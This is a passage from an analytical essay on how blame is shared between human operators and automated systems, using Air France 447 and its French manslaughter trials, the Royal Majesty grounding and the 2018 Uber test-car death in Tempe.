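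Elish argues that operators take the blame because, while automation means "control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly". An airliner's computers fly most of the route, and its engineers decided years earlier what the pilots could make it do. Yet a decades-old US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it.

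One of her two main examples is the Three Mile Island accident. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later emerged that managers had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves, and had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

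### Air France flight 447

Elish's other main example, a crash in which the pilots made serious mistakes, is a harder test of her idea. The timings here come from the BEA.

On 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later, it was cruising at 35,000 feet with two copilots in the cockpit and the captain away resting. Ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the external tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The flight controls changed to "alternate law", a mode in which the computers no longer prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

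The copilot at the controls raised the nose. The other copilot saw that they had lost their speed readings and told him several times to descend. The first copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and had already lost a lot of speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The first copilot applied full power and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. When the captain came back, a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute.

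The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it, then stopped even though the stall was getting worse. The warning depends on a measurement of the angle at which the wings meet the air, and the computers reject that measurement when the measured speed falls below 60 knots. When the copilot at the controls lowered the nose, the measurement became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. The false speed readings that began the emergency lasted about a minute at most, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

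The BEA describes the accident as a succession of six events. The first is the disagreement between the measured speeds, and the other five are the crew's errors or omissions. It then explains the crew's behaviour mostly by conditions that the copilots had not created. Neither had been trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their displays showed no clear message that the speeds disagreed. Airbus, Air France and the regulators had exchanged much technical information about icing probes, but had not noticed that crews were repeatedly failing to apply the procedure. Airbus and Air France were already replacing the probes, and the first aircraft had received its new ones on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off.

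Complacency in the strict sense explains little of the accident, because the crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected. The accident fits Bainbridge's argument about faded skills much better. An internal Air France safety report had described some long-haul pilots' flying abilities as poor.

Elish argues that the pilots were blamed partly because of certification standards. Under these standards, she writes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot of flight 447 met that requirement. No certificate covers the combination of an autopilot and a startled pilot, so when the combination fails, the pilot is the only component left that can be said to have malfunctioned. This is her strongest argument, and the BEA's findings partly support it. Certification assumes a crew of ordinary skill with appropriate training,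 but the BEA found that nobody had defined how to check whether the training was appropriate.

Her evidence about the press is thinner, consisting of a handful of examples and no count. She writes that American news outlets led with the pilots, and quotes a CNN story that didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake". Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when the manufacturer was already known to be at fault, and because the technicians could detect the malfunction only through patients' complaints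 of pain.

Elish accepts that the pilots of flight 447, by contrast, had enough information to react. Her argument therefore supports reducing their share of the blame rather than removing it, but it doesn't establish how large the reduction should be.

### The French trials

The pilots were dead, so French prosecutors could not charge them. The case was against the two companies, for involuntary manslaughter. Investigating judges dropped the charge in August 2019, according to the Paris appeal court's chronology (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Other judges revived it in May 2021, and the companies stood trial late in 2022.

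On 17 April 2023 the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023) reports that the judge found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France. Airbus had not ordered the replacement of the type of probe involved in earlier incidents, and had not combined reports from different airlines to see the pattern. Its display gave the pilots less detail about the faults than the aircraft was sending to engineers on the ground. Air France had not reminded its pilots of the earlier incidents. But the judge could not establish that any of this had definitely led to the crash, and said that "a probable causal link isn't sufficient" for a crime. The companies still had to pay compensation under civil law.

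Prosecutors appealed ten days later. After a hearing that ran from 29 September to 27 November 2025, the appeal court convicted both companies on 21 May 2026 and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) sets out the faults it found:

| Company | Fault |
|---|---|
| Airbus | Its display did not explain the origin of the failure in the first seconds |
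| Airbus | It did not introduce a stall recovery procedure before the accident |
| Airbus | It kept the failure in the category "major" instead of "hazardous", which would have allowed the grounding of the aircraft |
| Airbus | It was slow to inform airlines, and through them their crews |
| Air France | It did not train crews adequately for the situation they met |
| Air France | It made too little use of its own crews' reports of icing incidents in 2008 and 2009 |

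The two courts largely agreed that the companies had been negligent but disagreed about cause. The appeal court held that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect, but certain" way, and rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash. Experts had told the court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.

"Certain" seems too strong for some of these faults individually. The crew did not respond to 54 seconds of stall warning, so they might also have missed a new message, and neither copilot called for the existing procedure for unreliable airspeed. It is much more plausible that better training, a clear message and prompt information would together have saved the aircraft.

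Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the appeal court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This makes more sense as a statement about who has to answer for the deaths than about what caused them. As a statement about causes, it would contradict the court's own description of the faults as indirect, since the copilot's control inputs were a more direct cause.

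The court's treatment of the regulator is also open to question. It held that Airbus's mild classification of the failure had kept the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which was not on trial, from ordering corrective action. But the BEA found that EASA had analysed the icing incidents itself, confirmed the severity rating and decided not to require new probes.

In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objected that the verdict contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the 2023 acquittal. It does, but the prosecutors at the appeal asked for a conviction. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a third full trial was possible if that court found fault with the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic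 Crash* (2026).

These convictions count against any general claim that operators absorb the blame for companies. In September 2026 a Paris court also gave the Spanish airline Swiftair the same maximum fine over a 2014 crash in the Sahel, as allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports. Elish's claim is narrower, because she was writing about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, where prosecutors charged the operator of Uber's test car and not the company. The companies' punishment also took 17 years and was slight, since each fine amounts to a few minutes of the company's revenue.

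### The case for holding operators responsible

Suppose an officer alone on a ship's bridge at night switches off the alarm meant to keep him awake and lies down. The autopilot made this tempting, and his employer may have overworked him. He still knew the rule, could have followed it, and knew whom he was endangering. If we excuse him because his behaviour had causes, we also have to excuse the manager who cut the crew, for the same reason. Holding the manager responsible requires a standard that doesn't excuse everyone, and some operators will be to blame under it too.

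Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose such a standard. They argue that operators in high-stakes work who follow a machine without looking at the evidence against it can be culpably negligent, even if they mean no harm, because their role requires them to take care. This applies only if an operator with the right expertise could have recognised the evidence with reasonable effort, and not if poor design or an unreasonable workload prevented it. The officer on the ship's bridge plainly fails to meet the standard. The answer is less clear for the copilots of flight 447. The stall warning was loud, but earlier warnings had stopped within moments, no visual display confirmed it, and the copilots had little experience of stalls.

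Jovchevski and his co-authors treat deferring to a machine despite having seen contrary evidence as a separate wrong. They cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The operators followed the system's classification of the targets although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. They could not claim ignorance of its faults, although they may have had only seconds to act on what they knew.

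Relatives of the dead also want to know who was responsible, and an explanation based on the whole sociotechnical system may not satisfy them. Daniele Lamy, who lost her son on flight 447 and leads a French victims' association, said after the appeal verdict that "justice has absolutely been done". Nelson Faria Marinho, a Brazilian who also lost his son, told the Associated Press that he wanted the executives of the time in prison, according to Newsday (2026). Deciding who was responsible can also clear others of blame. Lamy said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots, and their union called it unacceptable to place responsibility on the pilots alone.

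Shifting blame from the operator to the people who designed or managed the system may leave no one accountable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this in 1996 as "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that it becomes hard to hold any of them to account. She used the Therac-25 as an example, since its programmers and executives had all contributed to the overdoses.

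A made-up example shows how a court can reach this result without making a mistake. Suppose five organisations each neglect a different precaution, and each precaution would have had a 30% chance of preventing a crash. If the chances are independent, all five precautions together would have prevented it with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But a court that considers each organisation separately will find that its omission probably made no difference, and will acquit all five. The 2023 judgment is somewhat similar, because the court found five acts of negligence but no certain link between them and the crash.

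The law can avoid this by punishing neglect whether or not it led to a death, or by dividing compensation between several parties, as an American jury did between a driver and Tesla. Neither requires the operator to bear the whole burden just because the operator is easy to identify.

Philosophers also disagree about whether machines leave a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs and nobody is properly responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI causes no such gap. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome one. Flight 447 was not such a case, because people had made every relevant decision, though the courts struggled to establish what difference each decision made.

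Still, one reason to look beyond the operator first is that designers have more time to think. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, points out that designers of self-driving cars have "the luxury of time and forethought", which drivers lack. The copilots of flight 447 had less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected before the aircraft left its safe limits, whereas the Associated Press found that Airbus had known about problems with the aircraft's type of airspeed probe since at least 2002. But a manufacturer has to weigh thousands of possible problems, and it is easier to see which one was deadly after an accident.

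### Whether accountability makes operators more careful

A different argument for blame is that it might prevent accidents. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a mild version of this idea with 181 people using an automated aid. Those told beforehand that they would be accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors.

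The most likely explanation is that expecting to answer for their work motivated participants to check more carefully. If so, blame may not be necessary, because a bonus or an attentive supervisor could motivate people in the same way. The participants also expected to explain themselves to a researcher, which is very different from fearing prosecution. And this motivation can only prevent errors that more effort would prevent, so it would not have given the copilots of flight 447 the skill to fly by hand at 35,000 feet.

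Other tests of accountability have had mixed results. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tried it as a remedy in two groups and reported benefits for those who felt accountable. Mosier and colleagues found no such benefit when they imposed accountability on airline pilots, but their sample was small, and professional pilots may already feel accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, cites a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss as further evidence that accountability improves performance. Wilkins also notes that most accountability research is about how people deal with one another, and surprisingly little is about work with automation.

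Software design can weaken the effect of holding operators accountable. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that computer systems may make users feel less responsible for a decision. An employer who tells staff they are accountable, but gives them software that presents each decision as already made, undermines that message.

Accountability can also increase over-reliance if people expect more trouble for overruling the machine than for following it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Many respondents did not consider the software particularly reliable, but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues also describe American doctors who fear that prescribing against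 the advice of a drug-monitoring system will get them flagged as overprescribers. These people may be paying close attention and still defer to the machine because it is safer for them. An employer who wants independent judgement therefore has to protect people who overrule the machine for good reasons and turn out to be wrong.

### Just culture and its hard cases

Fear of blame can also make people hide their mistakes. Aviation depends on pilots reporting incidents that nobody else saw, and the BEA found that imprecise reports from crews often left investigators without testimony or a cockpit recording to analyse. "Just culture" is an attempt to encourage reporting while still holding people responsible. Under the European Union's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents, people in a just culture are not punished for actions that fit their training and experience, but "gross negligence,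 wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated".

Many organisations use a version with three categories. A manager consoles someone who made an honest slip, coaches someone who drifted into a risky habit without seeing the risk, and disciplines someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. To tell these apart, James Reason recommended asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same, a substitution test much like Dekker's.

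The copilots of Flight 447 acted only partly as other crews had. Other crews who lost their speed readings had also failed to apply the procedure. But keeping the nose up through a stall was unusual, since none of those known incidents had led to a serious departure from the flight path. The other crews may have had easier conditions, and luck may explain some of the difference. Nothing suggests that the copilots were reckless, since they were trying to save an aircraft they were aboard.

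Complacency is hard to place in the three categories. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, which a complacent operator fails to notice. It helps to ask whether the operator chose earlier to take a risk. One whose attention wandered after two hours of watching a screen did not, but one who started a film on his phone did. Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* examines this problem in war crimes, where an operator may fail to catch a machine's error about a target. If a crime requires intent, an operator who honestly trusted the machine may not be guilty of it, even if many people died.

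Blame is even harder to assign when a whole group shares a bad habit. Suppose a hospital requires pharmacists to check every dose that a computer recommends, but all of them have stopped checking the routine ones, and a patient dies from a routine dose that was wrong. The pharmacist passes the substitution test because any colleague would have done the same, yet she knowingly broke a clear rule. Punishing her would single her out for bad luck, but excusing everyone would leave the rule with no force. It makes more sense to blame the hospital's managers if they knew that the checks had stopped, or could have found out by counting them.

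Dekker has argued that who decides which category a case belongs in matters more than where the line between categories falls. An employer that classes an accident as recklessness by the operator protects itself. A prosecutor may not recognise the categories. The European regulation leaves national criminal law in place, and the French offence of involuntary manslaughter covers clumsiness and inattention, which a just culture would usually forgive.

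Protecting people who report safety problems is of little use if nobody acts on their reports. Air France's crews reported icing incidents in 2008 and 2009, and the appeal court convicted the airline partly because it had handled those reports badly.

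## What two accident investigations found: the Royal Majesty and the Uber test car

In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, an island off Massachusetts. In 2018 an automated car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The NTSB investigated both accidents, and its investigators had electronic records of what the machines did as well as testimony from the people supervising them. This evidence allows a more detailed account than the one people often start from when they argue about blame, in which either a careless operator or a careless company caused the accident.

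One way to test the competing accounts is to imagine each accident with one factor changed. The operator's monitoring helps explain the accident if a more attentive operator in the same job would have prevented it, and the system helps explain it if the same operator would have avoided it with better equipment or management. Both can be true, because when an accident requires two failures, removing either one prevents it.

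### How the Royal Majesty went off course

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 and ran aground on a shoal at about 10:25 the next night, with 1,509 people on board. Visibility was good and the sea was calm. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

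The trouble began within about an hour of departure, when the cable carrying the signal to the ship's GPS receiver came loose from the antenna. The cable lay unprotected on the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and they had painted over it at least twice. Investigators could not tell whether someone had tripped over it or damaged it during maintenance.

Without satellites, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which means estimating a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, which were pushing the ship west by about half a mile an hour. That is too slow to notice on deck, but it adds up to 17 miles over 33 hours. (The NTSB writes that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, which is the length of the whole voyage. Its own records show that the satellite data failed briefly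 52 minutes after departure and for good about 20 minutes later.)

The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm. Its three-inch-high screen displayed, in small type, "SOL", meaning that the receiver had no satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning. The receiver was in the chart room, though, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had connected nothing to it.

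The autopilot should have detected the problem too. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to mark its data as invalid during dead reckoning. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver that lost the satellite signal to send blank fields or stop sending data, so it had not programmed the autopilot to read Raytheon's mark. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions as if they had come from satellites.

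The autopilot also had a loud alarm for bad GPS positions. It calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded the alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. The loose cable disabled this check as well as the GPS position, because it left the GPS receiver dead reckoning with data from the same compass and speed log as the autopilot. The two positions agreed, so the alarm stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

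### What the officers did not check

Three officers took turns on the bridge in four-hour watches, and the captain visited often. Once an hour, the officer on watch read the position from the GPS receiver and plotted it on a paper chart. All three knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant but testified that they did not see the letters on this voyage. If the officers kept to this hourly routine, they missed the letters about 33 times over nine watches.

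These officers looked at the right display but did not take in what it showed, like the volunteers who missed faults on gauges laid over the target they were following. They may have learned from experience to ignore the letters. The ship's GPS had often lost its satellites for a few minutes, and the loud alarm had usually sounded when it did. The NTSB suggests that the officers had come to rely on that alarm instead of the receiver's display, a habit that Wiener and a colleague had described in 1980 as "primary/backup inversion".

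The hourly plots could not reveal the error, because they used the same GPS positions as the autopilot. But the ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which works out a position from the signals of radio stations on land, and it showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The officers could have compared the positions from the two receivers whenever they went to the chart room to plot.

This is the best evidence from the Royal Majesty of complacency in the strict sense. The check would have taken very little time, and missing a failure could have killed many people, so an ideal officer would have checked often, even with a GPS that had been reliable for more than three years.

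The second officer said he treated the Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them about a mile apart. This can hardly be right, because if the ship drifted steadily, the GPS position was already wrong by about 14 miles. He may have been protecting himself, or falsely remembered making a check he usually made, as the pilots in the false fire-warning experiment remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

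Plainer signs appeared near the coast. At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy. The object was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles to the west. The coincidence was bad luck, and a fairly careful officer could have made the same mistake.

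The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., had much better evidence that something was wrong. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights in the direction of Nantucket, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He had also halved the radar's range to six miles, which left the island off the screen.

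At about 8:42 p.m. a fishing boat's crew tried to radio a cruise ship they had seen in an unusual place. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the ship's second officer did not respond, partly because the position the fishermen gave was about 17 miles from where he believed he was. Because he was wrong about the ship's position, the warning seemed meant for someone else.

The ship also had a depth alarm, which the officers normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. Someone had left it at zero, the setting used in harbours. The NTSB found that, at its usual setting, the alarm might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

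### What would have prevented the grounding

The NTSB's finding of probable cause begins with "the watch officers' overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge. It then names three more causes:

- The cruise line had not trained its officers adequately.
- The bridge system and the procedures for using it were badly designed.
- The second officer had not acted on several signs that the ship was off course.

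As contributing factors, the NTSB lists inadequate international standards for training officers on such bridges, and for designing, installing and testing the equipment.

A different second officer would probably have prevented the grounding. When red lights were reported where there should have been open sea, the officer needed only to look at a chart or increase the radar's range. The NTSB concluded that ordinary good seamanship by the chief officer and the second officer would have been enough to prevent the grounding.

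Replacing any one of the officers on the first day might have changed little, because the other officers and the captain trusted the GPS in the same way. The mistake all four made probably had something to do with what they shared. None of them had worked on a bridge like this before joining the ship, and the second officer had learned to use it in three weeks on the job. The cruise line had not bought the training that the manufacturer offered. The autopilot's manual warned that "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system" and suggested automating the supervision as well.

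Better equipment could also have prevented the accident with the same officers on board. An external alarm would have alerted them to the lost signal soon after they left Bermuda. An autopilot that compared the GPS with the Loran-C could have detected the error later. The NTSB concluded that the ship "probably would not have grounded" if its automation had suited the people using it.

The system account therefore explains the first 30 hours better than the last two hours. People could easily miss two small sets of letters, but poor design does much less to explain why an officer reported a buoy he had not seen.

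Some later accounts add causes and damage that the NTSB did not find. In *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, Marx writes that the ship ran aground two days after leaving Bermuda, that it was lost, and that fatigue was partly to blame. The ship actually ran aground on the night after it left. Five tugs pulled it free the following day, and it was carrying passengers again two weeks after the accident. The NTSB ruled out fatigue because the second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two before his last.

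### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed her. The only person in the car was the operator, who sat in the driver's seat and whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

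The table follows the times in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go | The car and the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | – | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | 44 mph |
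| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car leaves a curve, about 74 metres away |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
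| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | 43 mph; the software begins to suppress braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but failed to predict where she was going. It normally predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, however, it stopped using the earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no history of movement.

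When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a history, its prediction was wrong for a different reason. It treated vehicles and bicycles as travelling along their lane, so it predicted that she would pass safely beside the car. It could classify objects as pedestrians but never classified her as one, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk. Smart Cities Dive wrongly lists "pedestrian" among the labels the software gave her.

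Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to look out for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians during tests. But Uber had not prepared its software to predict these crossings.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the danger and gave the operator time to take over. It did not warn the operator when this second began.

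After that second, the software could brake up to its limit only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A car braking steadily at a rate *a* from a speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At the software's braking limit, this gives a rough stopping distance of 27 metres, so the collision was unavoidable under Uber's rules. But Tempe police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres, slightly less than the distance available.

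Full braking could in principle still have stopped the car just short of Herzberg, but any delay before the brakes took hold would have used up that margin. Immediate braking at the software's limit would have reduced the speed of impact from 39 mph to below 20 mph. But Uber had also restricted how suddenly the software could apply the brakes, so the software would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit and had only 1.2.

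News reports simplified these rules in misleading ways. KPBS (2019), in an NPR story, reported that the braking system "was not designed to avoid an imminent collision". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software could brake to avoid one after the one-second delay if its limited braking would be enough. *Blind Spot* says that Uber had disabled the software's emergency braking and that the car slowed gradually instead, reaching 40 mph 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was actually travelling at 43 mph then, and it was slowing only because its route included a right turn ahead.

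Whenever Uber's system took control of the car, it disabled a separate safety feature, Volvo's own emergency braking. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo had solved both problems by the time testing resumed that December.

### The operator and her phone

After the crash, the operator told investigators that she had been watching the tablet that displayed information from the driving system. The NTSB repeated this in its preliminary report, along with her statement that she had not used either of her phones until she called emergency services. But the final investigation found that she had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes, and that her personal phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

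A camera inside the car recorded where she was looking. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or almost 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance a few months earlier. She knew the company's rules, which prohibited phone use in its cars and allowed it to dismiss people for it. The NTSB found no sign that she was tired or impaired by drugs.

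### What Uber and Arizona left undone

Uber's test cars originally carried two people. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual the software did. In the autumn of 2017, after fitting a tablet that made the recording easier, the company gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' Cruise, a competitor, used two people per car.

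A second person might have seen Herzberg. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. The real figure would probably have been higher, because one of them would have had a laptop to use. But the operator would also have found it much harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

Uber could have discovered the problem without a second person, because it had a camera pointing at the operator. Managers seldom looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The company therefore knew that its operators sometimes used their phones, but without systematic checks it did not know how often.

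Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and nobody whose only job was managing safety. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did it in addition to their main work.

Arizona did not require companies to apply for a permit to test automated cars, and a company with an operator in the car had to meet only the rules for ordinary traffic. No state official had to ask how Uber would keep its operators attentive. The governor suspended Uber's tests after the crash, but when the NTSB reported 20 months later, other companies could still test cars there under the same rules.

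At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked companies to submit reports on the safety of their automated cars, but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16 reports, although California alone had issued testing permits to 62 developers.

### Where the NTSB writes "automation complacency"

The probable cause in the Tempe case names only the operator. The NTSB found that she had failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed everything else as a contributing factor:

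- Uber's assessment of risks was inadequate.
- Uber supervised its operators ineffectively.
- Uber lacked adequate ways of dealing with "operators' automation complacency".
- Herzberg, whom drugs had impaired, crossed away from a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transportation department did not sufficiently oversee the testing.

The NTSB attributed Uber's three failings to an inadequate safety culture.

The NTSB uses the word "complacency" in its criticism of Uber, which it faults for failing to recognise and counter a well-known risk, but not in the part about the operator. A separate finding does apply the word to the operator, calling her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The NTSB supports this with research that includes the 1993 experiment and Parasuraman and Manzey's review. It also cites Moray and Inagaki, without mentioning that they objected to inferring complacency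 from missed failures.

That objection is weak here because the NTSB relied on both the missed pedestrian and video showing that the operator looked away far too often before anything went wrong. Any sensible monitoring rate for an experimental car at 44 mph would rule out looking at a phone for five seconds.

The evidence that automation caused her inattention is weaker. The show was already playing when the car reached the public road, so her attention had not worn out during a dull trip. Perhaps 73 uneventful laps had persuaded her that nobody needed to watch. But the NTSB's figures on where she looked cover only the last trip, so we can't tell whether she had watched the road more carefully on the early laps. People also use phones when they have to steer the car themselves.

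Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, used the word more freely in a separate statement. He wrote "Automation complacency!" after mentioning the operator's 73 laps, and again after describing Uber's decision to remove the second person. The evidence that Uber itself was complacent is more suggestive than conclusive. The company said that the new tablet had made the second job easier and that it wanted to run more cars. Those are reasons of convenience and cost, and managers can act on them without trusting the software too much.

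The two investigations also drew the line between a probable cause and a contributing factor differently, so readers should not give the distinction too much weight. The NTSB included the cruise line's poor training and the bridge's poor design in the probable cause of the grounding, but it classed comparable failings by Uber as contributing factors. The operator's deliberate use of her phone may explain the difference, although the ship's second officer had also deliberately told his captain something false. Someone who reads only the first sentence of the Tempe finding will learn that the operator was looking at her phone but nothing about Uber, which had left her to do the job alone.

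### Whether anyone or anything else would have saved Herzberg

An attentive operator probably would have avoided the crash. The NTSB estimated that a driver could have done so by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. This limit seems too strict, because the NTSB appears to have subtracted the time the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one that keeps its speed. With a stopping distance of about 21 metres, a driver could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking.

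But supervising a car is harder than driving it. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. An attentive operator would have had to see Herzberg and then judge that the car was not going to respond, which would have used up some of those 2.7 seconds. Most people watching the road would probably still have braked, and even late braking would have made the impact less severe.

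Better technology might have saved Herzberg without any help from the operator. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of her movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, obtained similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

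Uber also ran a simulation, in which its September 2018 software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weaker evidence, because Uber's engineers already knew about the crash when they improved the software.

The table sets out how far each account gets with the two accidents.

| Accident | Account | What it explains | What it leaves out |
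|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* | Operator | Why the officers did not compare the two receivers, and why the second officer ignored the lookouts | Why the loud alarm stayed silent, and why the officers and the captain all trusted the same display |
| *Royal Majesty* | System | How the loss of satellites went unnoticed by a crew with little training | The second officer's false report about the buoy |
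| Uber test car | Operator | Why nobody took over from the software in time | Why the software needed rescuing, and why only one person was there to do it |
| Uber test car | System | Why one person's inattention was enough to kill someone | Why this operator broke a rule that she knew |

The Tempe evidence doesn't show how other operators would have behaved, and this is its largest gap. On the *Royal Majesty*, several officers did the same job on the same voyage, so we can compare them. Uber caught 18 operators using phones, but it tested in five places and employed 254 operators in Tempe alone. Managers rarely checked, so the 18 could be nearly all the offenders or a small fraction of them. If the recordings had shown that half of the operators regularly looked at their phones, it would be much easier to attribute the problem to the job.

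Herzberg's part in the accident raises a similar question about design. She crossed in front of an approaching car, and the NTSB thought that methamphetamine might have impaired her judgement. But the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, despite signs prohibiting people from crossing there. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

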